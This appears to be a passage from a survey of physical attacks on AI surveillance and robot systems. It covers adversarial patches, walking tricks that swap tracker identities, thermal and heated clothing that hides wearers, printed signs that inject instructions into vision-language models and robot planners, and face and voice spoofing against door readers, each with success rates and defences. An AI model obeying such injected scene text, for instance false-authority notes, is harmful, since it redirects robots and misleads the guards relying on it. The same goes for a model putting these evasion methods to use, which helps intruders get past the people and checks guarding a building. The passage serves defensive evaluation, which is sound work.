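d(a, B) + d(b, A) < d(a, A) + d(b, B)

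Normally the right-hand side is smaller. But the Kalman filter assumes steady movement, so if Anna abruptly changes pace, her predicted position may be closer to Ben than to her. The correct pairing might then have distances of 0.7 and 0.3, totaling 1.0, while the wrong one has 0.4 and 0.4, totaling 0.8, so the tracker chooses the wrong one. If a guard had marked Anna as a suspect, the system would now be following Ben.

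Early attacks on tracking falsified the detector's bounding boxes. In recorded driving video, Jia and colleagues altered the image so that the detector lost a car's true box and drew a false one slightly to the side, which gave the track a false velocity. The false track could persist for up to 60 frames after the alteration stopped, and the tracker needed six detections of the real car to start a new track. Altering three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. These were digital changes to 20 video clips, and a physical patch would have to erase one box and create another at the same time.

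*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related attack in real scenes, using a printed patch that makes the detector draw an extra box overlapping the person. The tracker may then give the person's identity to the false box. In one demonstration the identity changed within 30 frames. In another, the tracker followed a stationary patch as if it were a pedestrian, and somebody who walked behind it received a different identity. Plain white, plain black and photographic boards of the same size had no such effect. The patches worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera and generally within 15 degrees of head-on. The physical evidence is mostly demonstrations, without a success rate over repeated trials, but it shows that a tracker can follow a nonexistent person. In a building, such a track could add to an occupancy count or set off a loitering alert.

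### Confusing a tracker by walking

The best recent physical experiment, in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a person could pass his identity number to somebody else just by how he moved near them, without using a pattern. From a rooftop overlooking a terrace, the team filmed one member walking in a straight line at about 1.1 metres per second while another approached and changed speed close by. The second walker knew where the camera was but not which tracker would process the video. The team performed each of two manoeuvres 40 times and ran the footage through six trackers, using YOLOv5 as the detector. As a control, they filmed people whose paths crossed at random.

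When the two walkers were dressed alike, the attack succeeded against four of the trackers in 27.5 to 45 percent of attempts, while those trackers confused people in the control footage 6 to 14 percent of the time. A fifth, BoT-SORT, made the error in 6.5 percent of attempts, barely above its normal 4 percent, and StrongSORT never made it. When the walkers dressed differently, the attack succeeded against the first four trackers in 22.5 to 32.5 percent of attempts. StrongSORT was tested in so few trials that its true error rate could still be a few percent.

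In simulation, where a computer chose every step, the attack succeeded every time against SORT, the tracker it was computed for, and 74 to 93 percent of the time against the other five trackers. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the simulated and human walkers' results to human dexterity, so a robot might do better than their walkers. The person being followed also kept a steady pace, which people in a real lobby may not do when someone rushes up to them.

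Defences that look for suspicious patterns cannot stop this attack, because every frame shows an ordinary person in an ordinary place. Comparing appearances helps when the two people look different, but it can fail when one person partly covers the other and the tracker's box contains both. Depth measurements or a second camera can separate people who overlap in a flat image. Operators could adjust the motion model to allow for sudden changes of pace, but the tracker might then mix people up more often in normal use. Of the six trackers, StrongSORT resisted the attack best and was also the slowest.

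How much a swapped identity matters depends on the alarm rule. If the rule is to send a guard whenever anyone is in a closed office, the alarm still works because the system detects both people. Rules that depend on tracking one marked visitor, or on timing how long each person has stayed, can fail even when the system detects everyone.

### What a thermal camera measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. The power radiated per unit of area is

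M = εσT⁴

where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Skin at 33 °C therefore radiates about 19 percent more than a wall at 20 °C with the same emissivity. The camera's lens focuses this radiation onto a grid of sensitive elements, and the electronics turn each reading into a shade of grey. The camera needs no lamp and works in complete darkness. It does not see through walls or clothing, and ordinary window glass blocks most of the radiation it measures.

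A printed pattern works on a normal camera because its inks reflect different colours of visible light. But most inks and fabrics have similar emissivities, and the print takes on the temperature of the cloth beneath it, so a shirt covered in bright shapes can look plain grey to a thermal camera. Some prints do show up, because sunlight warms dark areas more than pale ones and metallic inks radiate less. To fool a thermal detector reliably, however, an attacker has to control how warm each part of the garment looks.

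### An ordinary coat with a hidden thermal pattern

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coat with insulation on the inside, designed to fool person detectors that use thermal cameras. The insulated areas keep body heat from reaching the outer surface, so they look dark to the camera, but the coat looks normal in visible light. The researchers built 3D models of a person and a coat, covered them with real thermal photographs, and searched for a layout of insulation that worked from every side. More insulation did not always help. In the group's earlier work, a fully insulated garment had only a weak effect, perhaps because an evenly cool figure still has a human outline.

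The researchers filmed eight volunteers with a FLIR T630sc thermal camera at distances of three, five and seven metres. The volunteers turned on the spot in a coat with insulation placed in a computed layout, in one with the same amount of insulation placed at random, and in an ordinary coat. The 100 videos, half of them filmed indoors, yielded 6,000 images. YOLOv9, which the researchers had retrained on thermal images, missed wearers of the computed layout in 80.1 percent of images indoors and 76.9 percent outdoors. The figures were 26.5 and 23.0 percent for the random layout, and 7.1 and 8.4 percent for the ordinary coat. Most of the effect therefore comes from the layout rather than the insulation itself.

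At five metres, the coat kept a success rate above 77 percent from all sides. When the wearer faced the camera, it worked in more than 78 percent of images up to eight metres, but the rate fell quickly beyond that distance. Crossing the arms covered part of the pattern and reduced the rate to 61 percent for people standing and 56 percent for people sitting. Hot weather also weakens the pattern, because above about 30 °C the insulated areas come close to the temperature of the rest of the coat. After five hours of wear, the rate had fallen only from 83 to 78 percent.

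The choice of detector mattered more than any of these conditions. The coat computed against YOLOv9 succeeded in 50 percent of images against YOLOv8 but in only 19 percent against DINO, a transformer detector. A second coat, computed against three detectors together, succeeded in 68 percent against YOLOv8 and 57 percent against DINO. The best software defence, adversarial training, lowered the simulated success rate only from 86 to 75 percent.

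These rates are all for single images, and the 6,000 images come from only 100 videos, so they are far from 6,000 independent trials. Zhu and colleagues also used a detection threshold of 0.7, as high as the one in the tests of the printed T-shirt. Their figures show that thermal detectors have the same kind of weakness as ordinary ones, but do not measure how likely a person is to walk the length of a corridor unnoticed.

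### A shirt that works on both kinds of camera

A printed shirt would fail in a building that pairs visible and thermal cameras, because the thermal camera still picks up the wearer's heat. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to fool both at once in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, presented in June 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Their garment looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches on its built-in heating. A coloured pattern for visible cameras and a warm pattern for thermal ones then form fully within 50 seconds.

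The team filmed the shirt with a DJI Matrice 4T, a drone that carries both types of camera, in places including a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. They report a success rate above 80 percent. The shirt hid its wearer from both detectors at up to 30 metres and at viewing angles within 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres the coloured pattern became too small and blurred to work, but the thermal pattern still worked. This range cannot be compared directly with the eight metres for the insulated coat, because the lens and the detector determine how much detail remains at a given distance.

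The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, especially for visible-light cameras. Long and colleagues show the limits of distance and angle with example images rather than counted trials. In their digital tests, the thermal pattern succeeded 80 to 89 percent of the time on one standard set of images, while the visible pattern succeeded only 38 to 54 percent of the time on another. The physical shirts used the ten best patterns from the digital tests, which may explain part of the difference.

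Heating lets the wearer pass reception looking like anyone else and activate the pattern later, which a printed shirt does not allow. The system will already have a track for him, and that track will end in the middle of a room instead of at a door. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend checking for such breaks, and for cases where results from the visible and thermal cameras differ.

### What a test has to cover

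In their April 2026 survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by their effect on a whole surveillance system, and they classify attacks in four ways. Task persistence is whether the system decides from single frames or from evidence gathered over time. Sensing modality is the type of camera, which can be visible, thermal or both. The physical carrier is the object that carries the attack into the scene, such as a printed board, a garment or a heated device. The operational objective is the failure the attacker wants, which may be a missed person, a detection of someone who isn't there, a swapped identity or evasion of two sensors at once.

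The survey argues for testing all four because success in one respect is little guide to success in the others. A pattern that hides a person in most frames may achieve nothing if the tracker recovers him a moment later, while one that hides him less often may do more damage if it causes the tracker to give him the wrong identity for the rest of the recording. Results from visible-light cameras can overstate or understate the risk at a site that also uses thermal ones. The carrier matters because a guard would notice a large printed board but not a black T-shirt, and because testing a heated garment while it is switched off will not reveal a problem.

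Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange the tests in five stages: digital trials, physical trials in a laboratory, changes of distance and camera, success over many frames, and combined sensors with attacks that the wearer can switch on. Most papers cover only the early stages. The insulated coat was tested at several distances and in several types of weather, but its scores come from separate images. The rooftop experiment tracked identities through continuous video, but with a single visible-light camera. The heated shirt was tested against both visible-light and thermal cameras, but there is no published count of how often the wearer stayed hidden for an entire visit. None of the three experiments included a working building alarm, so none measured how often an intruder would get past one.

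## Written text that misdirects vision-language models

A person detector reports only where people are, but some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and a written request and responds in text. Such a model can summarise a night's footage for a guard or plan how a robot should sort objects on a table. Because it can also read text in the images, the meaning of the words on a printed sign may change its answer, without any computed pattern. A physical prompt injection is text placed in a scene that the model treats as an instruction.

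### How a picture and a request become one stream

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the usual design in three parts. A vision encoder V turns the image I into a list of vectors, a tokenizer T does the same for the written request p, and a language model L combines the two lists and writes the answer y:

y = L(V(I), T(p))

Each vector is a visual token, so an encoder that divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel squares produces 16 × 16 = 256 of them. If the request adds 40 tokens, the language model receives 296 and uses all of them to generate its answer one token at a time. Some robots run a vision-language-action model. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) explains that this kind of model also takes in the state of the robot's body and outputs movements instead of text.

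A vision-language model can read a label because training gives a picture of a word some of the same features as the word itself. Training also teaches the language model to follow instructions, so it may follow one written on a sign. The model can often distinguish words in the picture from text in the prompt, but any difference in how it treats them is learned, and nothing in the design stops visual tokens from changing the task.

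*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker alters the task instruction, for example by breaking into a task queue. In indirect injection, the instruction stays intact and the robot picks up the hostile text through its observations. Securing the task queue blocks direct injection but doesn't stop the robot from reading a hostile notice on a wall. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists QR codes, labels and spoken words as other possible carriers.

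### A wrong label or a changed task

The simplest attack, called a typographic attack, uses written text to make the model misname an object. The model still does the task it was given but gets the answer wrong. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. In one result, shown in The Decoder, CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note.

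Vision-language models differ widely in how easily written text misleads them. *SCAM* (2025) measured their accuracy on photographs with and without misleading handwritten words. With the words added, accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent for one version of CLIP and from almost 100 to 87 percent for a version of SigLIP, a later model of the same kind.

A robot can store a false label and act on it later. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that fetches a named object. CLIP scored how well each object matched the request, and a score above 0.28 marked the object as the target. True targets scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker bearing the target's name scored in the same range as the true target, so no threshold could separate them. In 40 of 59 episodes (68 percent), the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker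 but three times a knife standing in front of one. The robot also stored the false label in its map of the room, and in several episodes it explored for some seconds, then came back for the sticker without checking again.

Without a sticker, the robot could complete the task or reach the final placement in only these 59 of the 1,199 episodes. The original robot also used a detector that does not respond to text, and Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other designs. Their experiment is good evidence of how a false label spreads through a robot's software, but it provides little evidence about how many robots are vulnerable.

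Other texts try to change the task by telling the model to do something the user did not ask for. The two kinds of text are harder to tell apart when a model only describes what it sees. *Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) sorts such descriptions into four groups: the model follows the sign's instruction, shifts its description towards what the sign claims, reports the words without treating them as true, or leaves them out. Only the first two count as successful attacks. The third is the most useful to a guard, who learns that somebody has put up a strange sign. In real photographs of an office, a home and a street, the attack succeeded in 56 percent of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 52 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 216 images included blurred, darkened and cropped copies of the same photographs, so they show far fewer separate scenes.

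### From a sign to a command

Burbano and colleagues tested whether signs could change the decisions of vision-language models in three tasks: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a car deciding what to do in traffic, and a drone looking for a particular police car. They used a second language model to propose short texts, then searched for the wording and colours that worked across many images. They tested the resulting signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, a smaller model with downloadable weights, using images that were not part of the search.

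| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The figures are the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving cases even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The police-car attack was typographic because it falsely labeled an ordinary car, while the driving signs gave the vehicle an order.

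The team also printed signs and photographed them from a small robot car with another robot in its path. GPT-4o output a command to go forward in 88 percent of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5 percent with the sign beside it and 4 percent without a sign. In one answer, GPT-4o described the obstacle and mentioned the risk of a collision but still directed the car to proceed because of the sign, so better object recognition would not have prevented this error.

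An attacker in a building will rarely know what the user will ask. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, therefore wrote texts that addressed the assistant by name and told it to give a fixed reply to any question. They tested ten models in simulated streets and interiors, using more than 100 requests for answers, plans or directions. The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time for most combinations of model and task, but only 16 to 35 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team then put a camera on a small vehicle and drove it through an office, along one floor of a building and outdoors. In this test, the attack succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time on navigation tasks across six models.

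The percentages from Ling and colleagues are not comparable with those from Li and Chen. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the target word appeared in the answer, so a model that quoted the sign to reject it could count as fooled. Li and Chen would have put that answer in their third group.

### When the camera cannot read the sign

Text loses its effect when the camera cannot resolve it. In Ling and colleagues' physical tests, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93 percent at one metre to 70 percent at four and 36 percent at five. Motion blur on rough ground reduced the rate to 30 percent. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the rate was between 3 and 31 percent for all six models, so the team's description of the attack as highly robust to viewpoint changes holds only for smaller angles. These figures do not establish a safe distance, because larger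 print or a sharper camera would extend the range.

Wearable cameras often come close to signs. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 600 digitally altered images and more than 200 photographs taken indoors through Meta's smart glasses. Three of the six attacks targeted decisions, making the model refuse a request, give a wrong direction or overlook a hazard such as stairs. The other three targeted content, producing offensive language, a hostile description of a person or a slanted account of an event. Some of the attack text was in Chinese or German, which the wearer might be unable to read.

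The paper's summary gives success rates of up to 60 percent in real settings, which seems to cover all six tasks together, since rates on single tasks were higher. In well-lit photographs taken within two metres, Qwen3-VL-235B, a large Alibaba model, gave the attacker's answer every time on all three decision tasks. GPT-4o did so in 62 percent of the hazard tests but never in the navigation tests. Most of the published rates are multiples of one twenty-sixth, so each probably rests on about 26 images. That is enough images to show that the attack works on some models, but too few to rank models with similar scores.

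### What the words claim

The wording of the text matters as much as its legibility. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a table with three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. They gave each model a photograph and a command to put a fruit in the correct basket, and the model returned the item to pick up and the basket to use.

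The 20 attack texts included five of each of four kinds: ordinary-looking labels for a basket or work area; announcements of a new sorting rule; messages claiming to come from the control system, the operator or a safety authority; and direct contradictions of the command. The 21st note, a harmless greeting, served as a control. Each note was tested ten times with every combination of three models, three table layouts and three forms of command, for a total of 5,670 trials.

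| Kind of text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| False authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All attack texts | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Harmless greeting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover the three forms of command. One named only the destination, another named the item and the destination, and the last spelled out the whole sorting rule. All three models did worst when the command spelled out the rule. GPT-4o followed the note in 32 percent of those trials and Gemini in 41 percent. Notes announcing a new rule never worked with the two shorter commands. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note a rule to replace.

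The zeros in the first row are reassuring for a workplace full of ordinary signs, at least when the command already specifies where things go. The evidence is weaker than the trial count suggests, because the experiment used only 63 different photographs and the repeats mainly measure how much a model's answer varies. No robot arm carried out the plans.

### Noticing the text and obeying it

Each model also gave a short reason for its plan. Samarakoon and colleagues searched these reasons for references to the note and split the success rate into two factors:

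P(success) ≈ P(mention) × P(obey | mention)

The first factor is how often the model mentioned the note, and the second is how often it obeyed a note it had mentioned.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed when it mentioned it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5% |

The attack succeeded almost equally often against GPT-4o and Gemini, because Gemini mentioned the note more often but also rejected it more often. Qwen mentioned the note about two-thirds as often as GPT-4o and, when it did, obeyed about a quarter as often, so most of the gap between those two comes from obedience. If Qwen had mentioned the note as often as GPT-4o but still obeyed at its own rate, the attack would have succeeded only about 7 percent of the time.

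The split matters to a buyer because a model with a low attack success rate may have read the note and rejected it, which shows some resistance to the instruction, or may never have mentioned the note, in which case it may have overlooked it and might obey a clearer one. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the note in only 11 percent of failed attacks, compared with 30 percent for Gemini. Mentions are an imperfect measure, since a model may take in text without mentioning it. The product of the two rates also matches the success rate almost automatically, because 99.9 percent of successful attacks came with a mention.

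A model's brand name is a poor guide to either factor. Qwen3-VL-32B was the most resistant model at the sorting table, but the similarly sized Qwen3-VL-30B gave the wrong direction in 96 percent of Li and colleagues' navigation tests. Many of the models in these studies are also well behind those on sale in late 2026. An operator needs test results for the model version and task planned for the building.

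### Three mitigations and what they cost

Samarakoon and colleagues repeated all the attack trials with three defences. Defensive prompting adds an instruction to ignore any text in the scene. In two-stage verification, the same model receives the photograph, the command and its own plan in a fresh session, and corrects the plan if the plan does not follow the command. Text masking uses character recognition to find writing and covers it with a plain colour before the model receives the image.

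| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Defensive prompting | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Two-stage verification | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Defensive prompting is the easiest defence to add, but it relies on the model to rank one instruction above another, and the attack disrupts that ranking. Even when the command spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time. A similar defence was much less effective in Li and Chen's virtual rooms, where it lowered the attack's success rate from 63–65 percent to 43–49 percent.

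Verification requires a second call to the model, which takes time, and the checker sees the same note as the planner. On GPT-4o and Gemini, the remaining failures mostly involved notes written to claim some kind of authority. A checker that received only the command and the plan could not be misled by the note. If the command names the blue basket and the plan names the green one, an ordinary program can detect the mismatch without a picture, but it cannot tell whether the robot picked the right object.

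Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but only because character recognition found the notes, which were all printed and in a standard position. Samarakoon and colleagues leave open whether the defences would work against texts optimised to defeat them. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own tests of simple defences, which used injections designed for undefended models.

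None of the three defences reduced the models' accuracy when the note was harmless. This is a weak test of whether the defences impair a robot's work, because sorting plastic fruit requires no reading. A robot that must find a numbered shelf or the right medicine cannot work with all the text covered, and an instruction to ignore text may cause the same problem. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure it.

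Selective masking is meant to keep genuine signs readable. Ling and colleagues compared covering all text with covering only listed keywords, and found that the keyword method let more attacks through, because hostile text need not contain an obviously hostile word. Li and colleagues instead used a separate language model to score how likely each piece of text was to be a malicious instruction, and blurred the text that scored high. This cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B on the three decision tasks from 100 percent to between 12 and 15 percent, which is still dangerous for a visually impaired person relying on the model at the top of a staircase.

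Checking whether a sign looks physically real helps only a little. Li and Chen asked a model to look for floating text or implausible angles, and the attack still succeeded about 40 percent of the time. Comparing successive camera views left the rate at about 50 percent. A real sign on a wall looks consistent from every angle, so comparing views reveals little.

### Warehouse robots and AI-reviewed video

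The experiments show that printed text can change a model's choice of basket, its order to a vehicle and its description of an office. None of them tested a working warehouse or a commercial video-review product, and much of the other research is further from real conditions. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several prompt-injection attacks that researchers have tried only in simulation. *When Prompts Control Robots* added the hostile text directly to the robot's list of observations, so it did not test whether the robot could have read the text through a camera.

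A warehouse robot has to read labels, so masking all text isn't an option. But the valid labels are known in advance, so a separate reader could extract the shelf or item number, check it against the stock list and pass only that number to the planning model, with all other text masked. No study here tested this arrangement, though it fits Burbano and colleagues' argument that checking who issued an instruction works only where the trusted parties are known in advance, which is more likely in a warehouse than on a street.

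*From bits to atoms* advises that the language model should not control motors directly. An ordinary program can limit the robot to permitted items and destinations, and a safety-rated interlock can stop the arm near a person regardless of the plan. The program also needs a safe response for when no plan arrives in time. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies one possible cause of such delays, scene text that makes a model reason for too long instead of giving a wrong answer.

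For AI-reviewed video, the likely harm is a false summary. A model might describe a break-in as maintenance work because a sign in the picture labeled it that way. This is an inference from the tests on photographs, but the consequences would be serious if a guard saw only the summary. An operator can keep the original video and use a separate motion or person detector whose alerts the language model cannot cancel.

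The model's stated reasons may also help detect attacks. In nearly every successful attack at the sorting table, those reasons mentioned the note, so searching them for mentions of signs would have caught almost all of these attacks. The search would do worse against the attacks on smart glasses, because in the navigation tests Li and colleagues counted a wrong direction as a success only if the model had not attributed it to the sign.

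## False faces and voices at the door

The patterns and signs described so far make a camera overlook somebody or misdescribe a scene. A face or voice reader at a locked door has the narrower job of checking that the person outside is a particular employee, so an intruder usually wants to be recognised as someone else.

### Comparing a sample with a template

When an employee enrols, a network converts photographs of her face or recordings of her voice into a list of numbers called a template. At the door, the same network converts a new sample into another list, and the software measures how closely the two agree. A common measure is cosine similarity:

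s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the template and v is the new sample. The score s is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The door opens if s reaches a threshold τ. Because light, pose and expression change from day to day, every threshold produces some errors of two kinds:

FMR = P(s ≥ τ | different people)

FNMR = P(s < τ | same person)

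The false match rate (FMR) is how often the reader matches a stranger to the employee, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is how often it fails to recognise her. Raising τ lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require an FMR of one in 10,000 or better and recommend an FNMR below 5 percent. They allow far more false non-matches because a genuine user can try again or identify herself another way. NIST wrote these rules for logging in to networks, but they are a useful benchmark for doors.

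The FMR counts only impostors who show their own faces and make no effort to deceive the system. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested face-matching software, impostors of the same demographic group as their target succeeded ten times as often as random ones. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* gives a factor of about 11 for the median system in a later DHS round. A rate of one in 10,000 may therefore be closer to one in 1,000 for an intruder who resembles the employee, even without any deception.

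### Which defence stops which attack

A presentation attack puts a fake in front of the sensor, such as a photograph, a mask or a recorded voice. Data injection inserts false video or audio into the data stream after the sensor, much as an attacker on a building network can insert a false temperature reading. A pattern worn on the face can also prevent recognition.

| Threat | Main defence | What the defence leaves open |
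|---|---|---|
| Photograph, screen, mask, recorded or cloned voice | Liveness detection | False video inserted after the camera |
| Inserted video or audio | Authenticated sensor and signed data | A mask held up to the genuine camera |
| Pattern worn to avoid recognition | A door that stays shut unless it recognises someone | Alerts that depend on recognising a barred person |

Presentation attacks require the least skill. In *Context Sensing for Access Control in the Adversarial Home IoT*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reviewed sensors for homes and were mainly concerned with children, guests and flatmates. They noted that simple recordings fooled many voice interfaces, and that a photograph or video of an authorised person could fool many widely used face-recognition systems because they did not check for depth or liveness. People at work can photograph and record their colleagues just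 as easily. NIST likewise says that biometric traits are not secrets.

### Physical signs of a living person

Liveness detection, which the standards call presentation attack detection, looks for evidence that a trait comes from a living person at the sensor. Depth is the most intuitive evidence. Some readers project a pattern of light onto the face and photograph it from slightly to one side. The distance to each point is

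z = f b / d

where f is the camera's focal length, b is the distance between projector and camera, and d is how far the point appears shifted in the image. The tip of a nose is a few centimetres closer than the cheeks, while all the points on a photograph lie on one flat sheet, even if someone tilts it. A well-shaped mask has the right depth, so the reader needs other evidence as well.

Skin reflects light differently from paper, silicone or glass. Some of the light enters the skin, scatters and comes out nearby, which softens shadows, and blood absorbs some colours more than others. The colour of the face also changes slightly with each heartbeat. Near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, is especially useful for detecting faces shown on screens. A phone display produces hardly any of it, so a face on the display that looks bright to the eye can be almost black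 to a near-infrared camera. Inks that match skin in visible light may not match it in near-infrared.

Motion can also help show that a face is live, because a living face blinks and its features shift relative to one another as the head turns. Slides by CITeR (2025), a research centre for identification technology, list the three categories of liveness check in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107. A passive check examines whatever the sensor captures. An involuntary challenge provokes a response that the person doesn't control, such as a change in pupil size. A voluntary challenge asks the person to blink at a certain moment or speak random words. A recording made beforehand cannot contain the right response to a random request, but voice-cloning software can speak any text it receives.

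Sound picked up by a microphone can help distinguish a mouth from a loudspeaker. Speech comes from a mouth and nose whose shape keeps changing, and at close range it includes small bursts of breath. A loudspeaker produces sound from one or a few vibrating surfaces. Small loudspeakers reproduce low notes weakly and add distortion, and a recording may also carry the echo of the room where it was made. Better equipment reduces these differences, and noise or distance hides them, so they are weaker evidence of a live voice than depth is of a real face.

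### Counting two kinds of failure

Testers score liveness detection separately from matching, with two rates:

APCER = attacks classified as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks / all genuine presentations

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER stands for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack, because averaging the results for a hundred printed photographs and five masks would hide a complete failure to detect masks. A third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), measures how often an attack passes both the liveness check and the match. NIST recommends an IAPAR below 7 percent.

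An employee also has to pass both stages. If the BPCER is 3 percent, the FNMR is 5 percent, and the errors are independent, the reader rejects her with probability 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 8 percent. In an office of 400 people, that is about 31 rejections every morning, and reception staff may start letting people in without checking.

### What independent tests found

Ngan, Grother and Hom, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, measured passive liveness software for NIST in 2023. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, DHS tested six active systems, which require the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, all made for checking identity by smartphone. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the test's standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met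 the standard for stopping attacks. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 percent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the standard for stopping attacks. One of them, from Idemia Public Security, accepted 3.3 percent of attacks, rejected 4.8 percent of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average, which would cause a queue at a busy entrance.

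In a trial by iBeta, an accredited private laboratory, Identy.io's software stopped all 1,500 attacks, including silicone and latex masks, and rejected one of 550 genuine presentations, or 0.2 percent, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Identy.io Earns Perfect Score in NIST-Certified Biometric Anti-Spoofing Test*. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies the same company's entry in the DHS rally, which also stopped every attack but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users. The procedures differed, and the software versions may have too, but the rejection rate was some thirty times higher in the rally, so a laboratory certificate is a poor basis for estimating queues.

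### Dim light, age and disability

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, looked for the conditions that cause such rejections. They photographed 634 paid volunteers with three smartphone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the suppliers had set to reject 1 percent of genuine users. Staff guided the volunteers in office light and in near-darkness. In a third set-up, an app took the picture automatically.

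| Result for genuine users | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rejection rate | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| Median rejection rate | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Systems below 3% on all three phones | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few systems failed badly. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66 percent of people on one phone and 4 percent on another. The choice of camera can therefore matter as much as the choice of software. The effect of automatic capture is less certain because the lighting in that set-up was also warmer and came more directly from the front.

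Howard and colleagues didn't test the systems against attacks. A system that accepts every mask could have scored perfectly, so their table can't show which product is most secure. A door reader may also have its own lamp, which would reduce the problem. The results are a good reason to test a reader at night, on the door where it will be used, before employees depend on it.

In an earlier DHS test with about 660 volunteers, active systems had an error rate of 9 percent for people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent for those aged 46 and over. Older users were rejected significantly more often in ten of 12 combinations of system and phone, while sex, race and skin tone had no consistent effect, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Paravision (2026), which sells passive software and so has an interest in the finding, says that DHS again found higher error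 rates among older users for some active systems in the 2025 rally.

Both matching error rates also vary with age, sex and race, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks these differences. NIST's guidelines require the one-in-10,000 false match rate for every demographic group, with a single fixed threshold, so a supplier cannot comply by meeting that rate only on average.

Published figures on disability are harder to find. A voluntary challenge may be impossible for someone who cannot see the prompt, turn their head or speak clearly, and a reader at a fixed height may not capture a wheelchair user's face. A review by He and colleagues found that many sensors did not work for everyone because of age or disability. NIST requires a non-biometric alternative, which should be as easy to reach as the reader.

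### Cloned voices

Voice readers are also vulnerable to software that can now imitate a particular speaker. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They tested the cloned speech on a speaker-verification model set to accept only 0.01 percent of ordinary impostors, which is as strict as NIST's rule for faces. The model accepted 43, 56 and 83 percent of the clones, depending on the cloning system.

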